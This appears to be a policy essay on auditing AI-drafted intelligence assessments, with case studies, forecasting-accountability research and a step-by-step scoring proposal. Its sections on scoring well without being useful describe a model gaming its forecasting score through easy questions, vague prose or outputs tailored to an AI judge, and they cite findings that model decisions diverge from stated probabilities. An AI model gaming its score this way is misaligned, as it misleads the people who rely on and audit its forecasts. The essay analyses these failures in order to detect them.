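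The base rate makes this worse. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspicious ships carries nuclear parts, and that a chatbot recognises 99% of such cargoes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are generous to the chatbot. Of 100,000 ships, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so a flagged ship would have only a 9% chance of carrying nuclear parts. If an equally reliable, independent check by an analyst also came back positive, the chance would rise to about 91%.

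In the real case, the second step was using AI again to format the report. This added no evidence about the cargo, but Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the claim look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers may have trusted the claim as if someone had checked it a second time.

A source check might have prevented this on the day the analyst wrote the report. Someone would have had to ask which line of the manifest or which intercepted message identified the cargo as nuclear parts, and then read it. The officials who looked into the report just before the operation found the error without boarding the ship, which suggests the necessary information was already available. They could apparently see that the claim had no support without knowing the real cargo, which CNN could not determine.

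Retellings of the story disagree about the analyst's role. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a Special Operations Command analyst found that AI had generated the report. In Schuler's account, an analyst from that command produced the report and officials found the error. Readers would have to go back to CNN to settle the point, just as the military had to go back to the underlying intelligence.

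#### The official response

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which supplied the intelligence about the cargo, answered CNN's requests for comment. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either. The public evidence therefore comes from CNN's anonymous sources. The report itself isn't public, so nobody outside the government can say whether it gave a probability, named its sources or mentioned AI.

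Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then called for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give the inspectors unrestricted access, and wanted more public disclosure of the findings. They also raised public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran, and wanted to know whether there had been other serious failures that the government hadn't disclosed. If the reports about Minab are accurate, the error was again a wrong fact rather than a badly judged probability, and this time the strike went ahead.

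They criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the October 2024 memorandum on AI. Even while in force, the accompanying rule on analysis based solely on AI output might not have covered the ship report, because a human analyst asked the question and sent out the answer.

The senators also wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". An agency couldn't show that it had met that standard, but it could estimate its error rate. An auditor could pick 300 factual statements at random from AI-drafted assessments and check each against its source. If all 300 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This check takes days instead of years because it doesn't depend on future events.

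Even a low error rate may be too high for the most dangerous claims. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million people access to AI models. If each person asked one question a week and one answer in 10,000 contained an error in such a claim, there would be 300 of these errors a week. An agency can't have a second person check every answer, but it can require that check before a report leads to the use of force.

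The fabricated reports on Iraq also showed that when an agency finds an error, it needs to correct any work that relied on it. If other analysts or AI tools have already used the false cargo report, the agency can reliably find and correct their work only if each assessment records which reports its claims came from.

### Matching the check to the failure

The cases differ in when someone could first have found the fault, and that largely determines which check an agency needs.

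| Case | When someone could have found the fault | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons | Bad sources before publication; a habit of excess certainty only over many judgments | Source checks and a review of the reasoning, then scores |
| 7 October | Once Israel had the plan and saw Hamas rehearse it | Someone able to demand an answer to a new question |
| Abbottabad | Not from this case alone | Each adviser's scores on many similar cases |
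| Chinese ship | The day the analyst wrote the report | Comparing the claim with the manifest and intercepts |

Scores work best for repeated errors, such as a model writing 90% when the evidence usually supports 60%. They come too late to catch a false claim that could start a war within hours, and they don't cover questions that nobody asked. An agency with limited staff should therefore focus its source checks on claims that could trigger action on their own, and use scores to correct the model's recurring errors.

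Each of these checks also needs a different person to be responsible for it. The analyst who signs an assessment can reasonably be responsible for tracing its main facts, and whoever chose or monitors the model can be responsible for its calibration. Neither controls which questions the agency asks, so a senior official has to be responsible for the list of questions, including those the agency decided not to pursue.

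## Whether keeping score improves judgment or distorts it

An official who has to answer for a model's calibration will want it to score well. Better forecasts would raise the score, but so would easier questions or drafts too vague for anyone to mark wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to this kind of pressure. There is much less evidence about AI models, so most of the argument has to rest on how the scores work.

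### How people forecast when they have to answer for it

According to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), accountability covers who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. In a 1999 review of the experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only in fairly narrow conditions. Before forming a view, people must know that they will be questioned, and they must not know what their audience thinks. Otherwise they tend to defend what they have already said or, as Tetlock also told Beck (2017) in an interview, to conform to the audience's opinion. Intelligence analysts often know what their readers hope to hear, so they may be prone to conform.

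Many researchers also concluded that it was better to judge people by their methods than by their results. In laboratory studies, people who had to answer for results stuck longer with failing investments and thought in less complex ways. But most of these studies lasted a single session, which left no time to learn from mistakes.

From August 2014 to June 2015, one of the research teams competing in the US government's forecasting tournament ran a longer test with 1,850 volunteers and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. The researchers gave the main groups the same training and randomly assigned people to be judged on accuracy, on method, or equally on both. Half of the method score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from fellow forecasters,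 who rated the written explanations without seeing the probabilities.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and method | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.165 | 10.6% |

(The researchers used a scale from 0 to 2, so these scores are half of theirs.)

The people judged on method did worst, and they fell further behind as the season went on. The gap between individuals was about 0.01, smaller than the gap between group averages. But people judged on method wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed a forecast after reading an explanation, the new forecast was better 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation.

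In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate. So the methods were sound, but rewarding people for using them worked less well than rewarding accuracy. The same could be true of an agency's tradecraft standards. The mixed group lost little accuracy and explained itself nearly as well as the method group, which is a reason to use scores and reviews together.

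The experiment tested only one version of each system, and the volunteers saw a question resolve about three times a month, far more often than most analysts do. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether any scoring is better than none. An unscored group did much worse, at about 0.2, but the researchers had recruited it separately and hadn't trained it.

*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally didn't improve performance, and sometimes made it worse, on tasks that were politically charged or where chance played a large part. Many key judgments in intelligence assessments have both features.

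### The swing between missed threats and false alarms

A numerical example illustrates the "accountability ping-pong" that Tetlock and Mellers described in 2011. Suppose an agency watches 100 governments, half of which will become unstable, and warns whenever the signs of trouble pass a threshold. Stable governments sometimes show these signs too, so any threshold produces errors.

| Agency's situation | Correct warnings, out of 50 unstable governments | False alarms, out of 50 stable governments |
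|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 | 15 |
| After blame for a missed coup | 42 | 25 |
| After blame for crying wolf | 25 | 8 |
| With better discrimination | 39 | 11 |

These figures assume that the signs follow a bell curve in each group, with the averages one standard deviation apart in the first three rows and one and a half apart in the last. Across the first three rows, the agency knows the same amount about the governments and changes only its threshold, so critics can always find a new failure to complain about.

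Tetlock and Mellers argue that a standing record would reduce this swing. After a missed coup, a legislator could see that the agency had been missing about 15 in 50 all along, and could ask how to improve its discrimination instead of demanding more warnings. The Brier score penalises probabilities that are too high as much as those that are too low, so it would also expose analysts who inflate a threat to be on the safe side. Politicians would then have to say how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one attack, which Tetlock and Mellers doubt many would want to do. Few would admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radiological bomb, though zero tolerance would logically mean accepting endless false alarms.

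The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on an agency, and Tetlock and Mellers call their own version of these curves speculative. They also admit that the first agency to try might regret it, because it would reveal its mistakes and its scores might look worse than a prediction market's.

AI could make the swing faster. After a missed coup, a manager can add one sentence to a model's instructions telling it to take threats more seriously, and every draft on every country will change the same afternoon. An auditor can check the effect by running the model with and without the sentence on a list of open questions. If the probabilities rise by about as much for Denmark as for countries where a coup is more likely, the manager has probably only lowered the threshold for warning.

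### What training and feedback did for analysts

An agency could also use scores to teach. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course lasting three or four hours on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. One exercise asks trainees to choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on the spin of a wheel whose odds match their stated confidence. Trainees who prefer the wheel are less sure than they said, and should lower their stated confidence until the two bets seem equally good.

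Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, and said how sure they were of each answer. They also gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities, each range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right figure. At first they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false questions. After the course their ranges were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course had mostly made people less confident, and hadn't taught them to judge when confidence was justified.

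The averages could easily have hidden this, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Across both tasks, the analysts' bias fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction, was still 19 points.

The study had no untrained comparison group, and it provides little evidence about lasting effects because most analysts took the second test within days. But its main finding fits Friedman's result that officials who read about other people's overconfidence also improved almost entirely by becoming more cautious. Greater caution would be the wrong lesson for the Canadian analysts whose real forecasts were underconfident, especially on important questions.

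Regular feedback has a somewhat better record. Kelly and Mandel point to weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who get prompt feedback and are very well calibrated. They also review studies in which people improved after seeing how their stated confidence compared with how often they were right. Results are less consistent when people learn only the right answers, which can make overconfident people underconfident or increase hindsight bias. An agency that has scored its analysts' past forecasts could therefore show them their calibration by subject, which few analysts see now.

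### Who benefits from a model's good score

A model has no career to protect, which removes some of the reasons people hedge. But its vendor wants the contract renewed, and the manager who chose it would rather not explain a bad purchase. If the vendor tries twenty equally good versions and reports only the best result, that result will be partly luck. For example, if chance moves each version's Brier score independently by about 0.02, the best of the twenty will look nearly 0.04 better than it is.

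Keeping score may discourage cautious analysts from correcting the drafts they sign, even when they know something the model doesn't. If the record separates the model's probability from the published one, an analyst who changes 60% to 75% takes a personal risk, while an analyst who leaves it at 60% can blame the model. A manager could reduce this problem by reviewing each analyst's changes together rather than one at a time, and by asking why an analyst never makes any.

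### How to score well without being useful

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score on any given question by reporting the probability they believe. But they can still improve their average score by choosing easy questions. A forecaster who reports the real chance, p, has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which depends only on the question and is small whenever the answer is nearly certain.

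Suppose a model answers ten hard questions, each with a real chance of 60%. If it gives a probability of 60% for each, its expected score is 0.24. The vendor then adds ninety questions with a 99% chance, such as whether Switzerland will still have a government next month. The model answers these honestly too, with an expected score of about 0.01 each. Its average improves to about 0.03, although its forecasts on the hard questions are no better than before.

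Comparing the model with a simple benchmark removes most of this advantage, because a rule that always predicts no change also does well on Switzerland. But the vendor can then look for questions on which the benchmark does badly. If a president has announced that she will resign on Friday, a no-change rule might still give her departure a 2% chance. A model given this news will beat the rule by about 0.96 on that question, more than it would gain from years of slightly better forecasts about coups. No formula fixes this completely, so somebody with no stake in the score has to choose the questions.

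Sticking to the base rate is another safe strategy. Tetlock and Mellers wanted agencies to check whether some well-calibrated forecasters got that way by never straying far from it. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate departures from the base rate, but only slightly. If four of twenty countries each have a 30% risk of a coup and the other sixteen each have a 5% risk, the average is 10%. A model that assigns each country its correct risk has an expected score of 0.08, and one that assigns 10% to every country has 0.09. A minister would care a lot about knowing which four countries were at higher risk, yet the score improves by only 0.01. If the agency's managers also hate false alarms, the model's developers may decide that the improvement isn't worth the complaints.

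Vague wording keeps hard questions out of the score. Tetlock and Mellers invented a typical passage in which the North Korean regime will quite likely go on as before, but its leadership succession raises the possibility of a sharp turn towards either confrontation or conciliation. The writer could claim to have been right after almost anything, including an attack on Seoul. A language model trained on old assessments can produce such prose endlessly. If it writes 60 testable forecasts that average 0.05, and writes vaguely about 40 other questions on which testable forecasts would have averaged 0.22, its score is 0.05 instead of 0.12.

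A model can also raise its score by copying other people's forecasts, as some did by repeating market prices, or by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. To reduce the benefit of waiting, the tournament researchers scored the forecast each person had on file each day and averaged those scores over the life of the question. Someone who said 50% for three months and 99% on the last day got little credit for the 99%.

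Most of these tricks don't require anyone to intend to cheat. A manager who keeps the better-scoring of two model versions may be selecting for easy questions and vague prose without realising it.

### Training a model on its score

A developer could go further and train the model to minimise its Brier score. Rewarding a model only for right answers pushes it towards certainty, whereas with the Brier score, a model that estimates a 70% chance gets its best expected score by reporting 70%. Training can also cover thousands of questions, more than any analyst has time to answer.

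Training a model on its forecasting score strengthens whatever behavior raises that score. If the model only assigns probabilities to questions someone else wrote, its probabilities improve. If it also chooses what the assessment forecasts, the easiest way to raise its score is to replace uncertain questions with ones whose answers are nearly certain. If a second AI model decides whether events happened, the first may learn to write forecasts that this judge tends to mark as correct. A developer should therefore use the score to reward only the assignment of probabilities, and keep the choice and wording of forecasts separate.

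The choice of scoring rule matters too, particularly for rare disasters. Suppose the real chance of an attack is 2% and the model estimates 0.1%. Its expected Brier penalty rises by only about 2%, which could easily disappear in the noise of training. Under the logarithmic rule, which developers already use when they train a model on text, the expected penalty rises by about 42%. The logarithmic rule thus trains the model much more strongly to distinguish a small risk from a negligible one. Its drawback is that the penalty is infinite if an event occurs after the model gave it a probability of zero, so the developer has to set a minimum probability.

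Practice material is also scarce, because old events may already be in the model's training data and questions about new ones take months to resolve. Once a developer has trained a model on a set of outcomes, an agency can no longer use those outcomes to test it. The agency would therefore have to withhold some questions from the developer.

### When the answer is unwelcome

In early 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, judged that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had not directed the gang Tren de Aragua's entry into the United States. The judgment undercut the Trump administration's case in court. Just Security describes emails in which the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the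 president. The revision softened the language but kept the conclusion. Gabbard called the leak of the original a "politicization of intelligence". She fired the council's acting chair and his deputy within days of the revised version's release in May.

A calibration score would have helped little, because few outsiders could establish what Maduro had or hadn't ordered. Saved drafts are more useful in such cases. If both versions had included a probability, readers could have seen whether the softer wording meant that the analysts had become less sure or only more careful.

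Tetlock and Mellers hoped that a good record on forecasts with known outcomes would protect analysts. An agency facing an angry senator could show how often its judgments had been right, and critics would have to offer their own probabilities. This protection depends on leaders at least wanting to appear to care about accuracy, and Tetlock and Mellers thought even ruthless partisans would feel obliged to keep up that appearance.

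Leaders can also use reviews of past work selectively. In February 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 old assessments retracted or substantially revised, saying that they fell short of tradecraft standards and weren't politically independent. The order followed a review by the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) replies that former officials found no sign of bias or poor tradecraft in the three assessments that the CIA released. Stabile adds that one of them, a 2021 paper on women's growing role in white supremacist recruitment, has aged well. As evidence, Stabile cites a woman whom a US court sentenced in 2025 for soliciting hate crimes as part of a white supremacist network.

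One later case is weak evidence that the paper was sound. The more serious problem is that the public doesn't know how the reviewers picked these 19 assessments, or whether they left out others with the same faults. The public also lacks details of an accusation from August 2025, when Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 people. One of them writes in *Purged by Tweet*, published by The Steady State, a group of former officials, that the announcement accused them of breaking tradecraft guidelines without saying which.

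A scored record would make it easier to single out an analyst's misses, and also easier to expose anyone who does so. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes 200 forecasts at 80% will be wrong about 40 times. A critic who wants that analyst removed can publish 19 genuine misses. The analyst can rebut the charge only with the full list of 200 forecasts, so it matters whether someone other than the critic holds a copy.

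Firings may affect the forecasts themselves. In the commentary *What They Want to Hear*, former CIA analyst Curlee (2026) argues that the firings are teaching the agencies that silence is the only job security. Analysts who learn that lesson may avoid questions with unwelcome answers rather than write false probabilities, and the scores on the remaining questions could look as good as ever.

#### Pressure on a model

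A model has no career to threaten, but an official who dislikes its draft can change its instructions or run it again. This may be harder to detect than pressure on people, who object, resign or talk to reporters. For example, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) write in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that the council's acting chair refused to rethink the assessment on Venezuela.

An official may be able to get a lower probability just by running the model again. One leading model's repeated forecasts on the same question had a typical spread of about nine percentage points. If an official asks such a model for ten drafts and keeps the one with the lowest probability, that probability will on average be about 14 points below the model's usual answer. A 60% chance would become 46%, and the official could truthfully say that the AI wrote it. An auditor could catch this only if the system saved all ten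 drafts.

### Who could keep the record

Whoever keeps score needs enough access to score the forecasts and enough freedom to publish results that the agency's leaders dislike. Candidates for the role tend to have only one of these.

| Keeper | What it could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Every draft, source and model version | It marks its own work, and its director can end the project |
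| An inspector general | Most of the agency's files, including drafts | Belongs to the same government, whose leader may be able to dismiss the inspector |
| A legislature's committee | Finished assessments, and drafts if it can make the agency hand them over | Each party has reasons to publicise some errors and ignore others |
| An outside body | Declassified forecasts, or secret ones if its staff have clearances | Depends on the agency for access and for outcomes that stay secret |

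The agency has to be involved in the audit, because only it can record the model's probability when the assessment is drafted. It also knows about outcomes that never become public, such as what inspectors or informants later found at a suspected weapons site. But an internal reviewer has limited protection from pressure. Curlee and Feinberg note that ODNI's ombudsman for analysis answers to the same leaders who would apply it.

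Putting the scorekeeper outside the agency isn't enough either. According to Curlee and Feinberg, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog whose main power was to expose abuses, lost that power in 2025 when the administration fired its Democratic members. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board is also separate from the CIA, but few critics of the February retractions would trust it to keep score.

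ODNI would be the natural office to keep a record covering all the US agencies, since it already sets their analytic standards, but in 2026 it was in no condition to do so. Bill Pulte, its acting director that summer, dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council, by Curlee and Feinberg's count. A source told CBS News that those who left in an early round of cuts had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, has been trying to bring some employees back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). In October, DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton had also become the White House's AI czar. An official in charge of AI policy may find it awkward to publish evidence that the agencies'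 AI forecasts are poor. Nothing public suggests that Clayton has suppressed such evidence, but a scoring office should be able to publish poor results without depending on one official's willingness to release them.

Splitting the work among several bodies would help. The agency could send a legislative committee an encrypted copy of each forecast on the day it is issued, and keep the key. The committee couldn't read or leak the forecasts, but its copies wouldn't match the agency's records if the agency later dropped its failures or changed a number. An inspector general's staff could judge how forecasts turned out when the outcomes are secret. Following Tetlock and Mellers's idea of inviting critics in, each party on the committee could add some questions of its own before anyone knows the answers. For example, a hawk and a dove who disagree about China could each name something the Chinese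 navy would do within two years if their view were right, and say how far they would change their minds if it didn't.

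## An audit scheme for AI-written assessments, step by step

The record-keeper needs a fixed procedure for filling in the record. No agency has published one for AI-drafted assessments, so this scheme is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its steps separately and lawmakers have required a few of them, but nobody has publicly run the whole sequence on real assessments.

An invented key judgment can show how the steps fit together. At the end of February, a model drafting an assessment of a civil war writes that "government forces will probably hold Country X's main port through the spring". A minister will use the assessment to decide whether aid convoys should keep using the port.

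### Before release: writing everything down

An analyst first lists every claim in the draft that has a probability attached, including minor ones, such as a passing remark that the rebels may seek a ceasefire. The MITRE researchers did this by hand for finished estimates. For *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, two researchers read AI models' answers about an unfolding conflict and extracted the probabilities. A model could produce the list along with its draft, but a person should still search the text for probability words missing from the list.

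Each claim then needs a number, a date and a rule for resolving it. The port judgment has none of these, and "hold" is ambiguous, because the rebels might take the port in April and lose it in May. The analyst decides that the claim covers 1 March to 31 May and fails if the rebels control the main quay for 24 hours in a row. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the same format of a short question, detailed criteria and a date in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They had a second model reject questions with unclear criteria.

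The full record for the port might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Government forces hold the main port from 1 March to 31 May |
| Model's probability | 80% |
| Fails if | Rebels control the main quay for 24 hours in a row |
| Evidence for resolving it | Satellite images and the harbour log |
| Model | Exact version, instructions and search tools |
| Sources | Fourteen reports, each linked to the sentences it supports |
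| Human edits | Every change, with the editor's name, the time and the reason |
| Baseline | 85%, because defenders held on in 17 of 20 similar sieges |
| Related claims | Nine other judgments about the same war |

The model produced the 80% with its draft. The agency should also ask the model the same question in a separate session with a forecasting prompt, since the two answers may differ. The agency must also record the baseline now, because someone who chose it after the outcome could pick one that was easy to beat.

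The model's name alone may not identify it, because a vendor can change a model it hosts. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) used AI to score relations between countries and treated the saved results as the lasting record, partly for this reason. The entry for sources requires less new work, because ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* already obliges analysts to cite their sources. Federal News Network reported that a December 2024 standard extended the citation rules to commercial data and services that use AI.

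The closest precedent for saving the edits is a California law on police reports. Under *California SB 524 (AI Use by Law Enforcement)*, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, police must keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final version. They must also record who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report, and an officer must sign to confirm the facts. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the law, says the saved draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote. Police reports rarely forecast anything, but an intelligence agency could keep the same records.

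American intelligence agencies have some related duties. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs them to make their AI auditable, audit it periodically and list each model in a central registry. It also makes staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI, which Directive 203 doesn't do explicitly. But it doesn't direct agencies to keep first drafts or score probabilities. Parts of it rely on the 2024 memorandum that the administration has since revoked, so an agency would have to check what still applies. A law passed in December 2025, recorded in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how well its AI performs. Scoring forecasts would be one way to comply.

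Last, the agency seals the record so that nobody can later change the 80% to 70% unnoticed. A computer reduces the file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The agency gives the hash to an outside body before 1 March and keeps the file. If the file later changes or disappears, the outside body will know. The file should include some random text. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed everything else could try all hundred percentages until one produced the right hash. Forecasting contests already store forecasts before the outcomes are known, but no intelligence agency has said publicly that it seals AI drafts.

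### Testing the draft without waiting for the outcome

The port's fate is three months away, but an auditor can look for some faults the same afternoon.

#### Do the probabilities add up?

In a new session, the auditor asks the model how likely the rebels are to take the port, under the same rule. It gives 30%. Exactly one of the two outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. A gambler who sold a bet paying $1 on each outcome at these prices would collect $1.10 and pay out $1.00 whichever happened.

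Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that such a gambler could guarantee. Under their betting rules, if a claim has probability p and its opposite has probability q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. They fail any pair that reaches 0.01, roughly the result for 50% and 60%. The port's 80% and 30% give about 0.013, so the draft fails. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. For example, 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057, because a 1% risk is very different from an 11% risk.

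When Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024, it failed this check on more than half of the pairs. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in GPT-5.1, tested with a news search on ForecastBench questions. The reported squared errors correspond to typical misses of about 22 percentage points for a claim and its opposite, and 47 points for sets of three or more exclusive outcomes.

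*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models already handled exclusive and nested outcomes reliably. Its results may differ from those of Yuan's and Paleka's teams because, in their tests, the model answered each question separately and couldn't see its other answers. If so, a model may be fairly consistent within one assessment but much less consistent across ten that it writes in separate sessions.

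Consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found the closest link between the two in a check on conditional forecasts. In the port example, the chance that the rebels cut the supply road, multiplied by the chance that they take the port if the road is cut, should equal the chance that they do both. Models that came closer to passing this check tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the check on opposite pairs, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of this link exists only because better models tend to do better at everything.

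A model can also pass these checks while forecasting badly. One that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile inconsistent forecasts without special training, the resulting forecasts were perfectly consistent, but their Brier score was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts. An auditor should therefore use these checks only to find bad drafts.

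#### Does rewording change the answer?

The auditor next asks about the port in several other ways, such as whether the government will "keep" it or "avoid losing" it. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' forecasts depend on how the prompt frames the question, and o1-mini failed Paleka and colleagues' rewording check more than half the time. An agency could copy the design in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which keeps the scenario and the decision the same and changes only whether a sentence presents the probability as a gain or a loss. In the invented case, the answers stay between 76% and 82%, which is good enough.

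But a model's answers could be stable because they depend little on the question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that bases confidence only on the question's difficulty, ignoring the answer. Its calibration error was just 0.01, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. They then tested ten real methods on 11 models. Most gave steady ratings when only the wording changed, but their ratings also barely changed when the answer's meaning did. These were factual questions, not forecasts, but an auditor should still test whether a change in meaning moves the probability.

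For the port, the auditor moves the deadline from the end of May to the end of November, and the model gives 79%. This is logically possible, because it is no higher than the 80% for the shorter period. But the two numbers imply that if the port holds through May, it has about a 99% chance of holding for the next six months. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of holding for all nine months would be about 51%, so the deadline apparently had little effect on the model's estimate.

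#### Do repeated runs agree?

The auditor runs the original request ten times and gets answers from 70% to 86%, with an average of 77%. Published results on repeated runs can seem more reassuring. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance came from differences between responses, not between runs. In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, repeated runs had a correlation of 0.93.

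Those figures depend partly on how varied the questions are. If a model's forecasts range widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, a 96% share still leaves a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs on the same question. An agency can reduce this noise by averaging ten runs. It should set that rule in advance and save all ten runs.

#### Does the model act on its stated belief?

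*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's decisions match the probabilities it states. For the port, the auditor would ask for the probability in one session, then give the model the same reports in another session and ask whether convoys should keep using the port. A single mismatch is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the model may give more weight to losing a convoy than the auditor does.

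Over many cases, the model should recommend sending convoys more often as its stated probability that a port will hold rises. Once the auditor knows that probability, the model's recommendation shouldn't help to predict whether the port holds. Suppose the model gives two ports an 80% chance of holding but recommends against using one of them. If the ports it recommends against fall more often than others it rates at 80%, it must have used information in its recommendations that it left out of its probabilities.

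Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with four models or settings, using 200 cases for each task. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually only a modest amount for the stronger models. Adding the decision improved predictions of the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 15% for a smaller Llama model. An agency would have to repeat the test on its own kind of question, since a model that is nearly consistent about heart disease may not be consistent about wars.

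The port draft has failed one check, and its answer on the deadline was doubtful. The analyst receives these results with the draft and also reads a new report that the rebels have brought up artillery. The analyst lowers the probability from the model's 80% to 70%, records the reason alongside the original figure, and publishes "likely to hold (about 70%)".

### After the deadline: resolving and scoring

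On 12 May the rebels seize the main quay and hold it for 31 hours before government troops retake it. The government controls the port at the end of the month. Under the sealed rule the claim has failed, although someone defending the assessment could say that the government had held on through the spring.

The reviewers who decide this shouldn't know the forecast. MITRE's judges didn't, but when a forecast was prominent, it is harder to find people inside the agency who haven't seen it. The auditor could use staff from an unrelated office and give them the port question in a batch, with some questions worded in the opposite direction so the wording doesn't reveal what the agency expected.

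The deadline has to stay fixed too. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* allowed at least a week for each event to happen, and warns that a shorter or longer period could have changed how some events counted. If the agency could extend a deadline whenever an expected event was late, it could turn many of its misses into successes.

AI could do some of the work of determining which events happened. Paleka and colleagues used a model with internet access to resolve questions and measured an error rate below 5%. Errors at that rate matter little for common events. If 80% of a set of events happened and the resolver was wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would record 77% as having happened. But if only 2% happened, it would record almost 7%, and a well-calibrated model would appear to badly underestimate the risk. A person should therefore check every rare event that an AI resolver records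 as having happened.

The auditor scores the draft, the edited version and the baseline separately.

| Forecast that the port would hold | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 80% | 0.64 |
| Edited version | 70% | 0.49 |
| Baseline | 85% | 0.72 |

The editor scored best here, but would have scored worst if the port had held. To find out whether such edits help, the auditor needs many claims that an editor lowered from 80% to 70%. The two versions score equally well if 75% of the events happen. If the real figure is 70%, as the editor believes, the auditor has to tell 70% from 75%, which takes about 610 independent claims. No agency has published a comparison of its AI drafts with the edited versions, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts are improving the drafts.

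### How many claims an audit needs

The number of claims depends on how small an error the auditor wants to detect. If the model states a probability p₀ and the events really happen with frequency p₁, the approximate number is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly faulting a well-calibrated model to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a model that is off by this much. For a claimed 80% and a true 70%, the formula gives about 137 claims. A well-calibrated model should be right on about 110 of these, and the auditor would flag a model that got 100 or fewer right.

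| Stated probability | Real frequency | Independent claims | Claims in groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 137 | 384 |
| 80% | 75% | 528 | 1,478 |
| 2% | 5% | 233 | 653 |

The last column adjusts for related claims. The ten claims about this war, for example, provide less information than ten about different countries. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same group, the auditor has to multiply the number of claims needed by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, which raises 137 to about 384.

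In an extreme case, every claim in the record might depend on one regional war and have a correlation of 0.2 with every other claim. However long that record grew, an auditor could never learn more from it than from five independent claims. An auditor who wants a useful record quickly should therefore look for claims about unrelated countries and subjects rather than more claims about the current crisis.

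Running the model more often doesn't help either, because a thousand forecasts of one siege can still be checked against only one outcome. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), the US government's forecasting tournament had over 9,000 participants but only 600 questions. The organisers therefore had at most 600 outcomes to learn from.

The formula is only approximate for rare events. Of 233 claims given a 2% probability, about five should come true if the model is right and about twelve if the true risk is 5%. Calculated exactly, the chance of catching this error is about 73%, not 80%.

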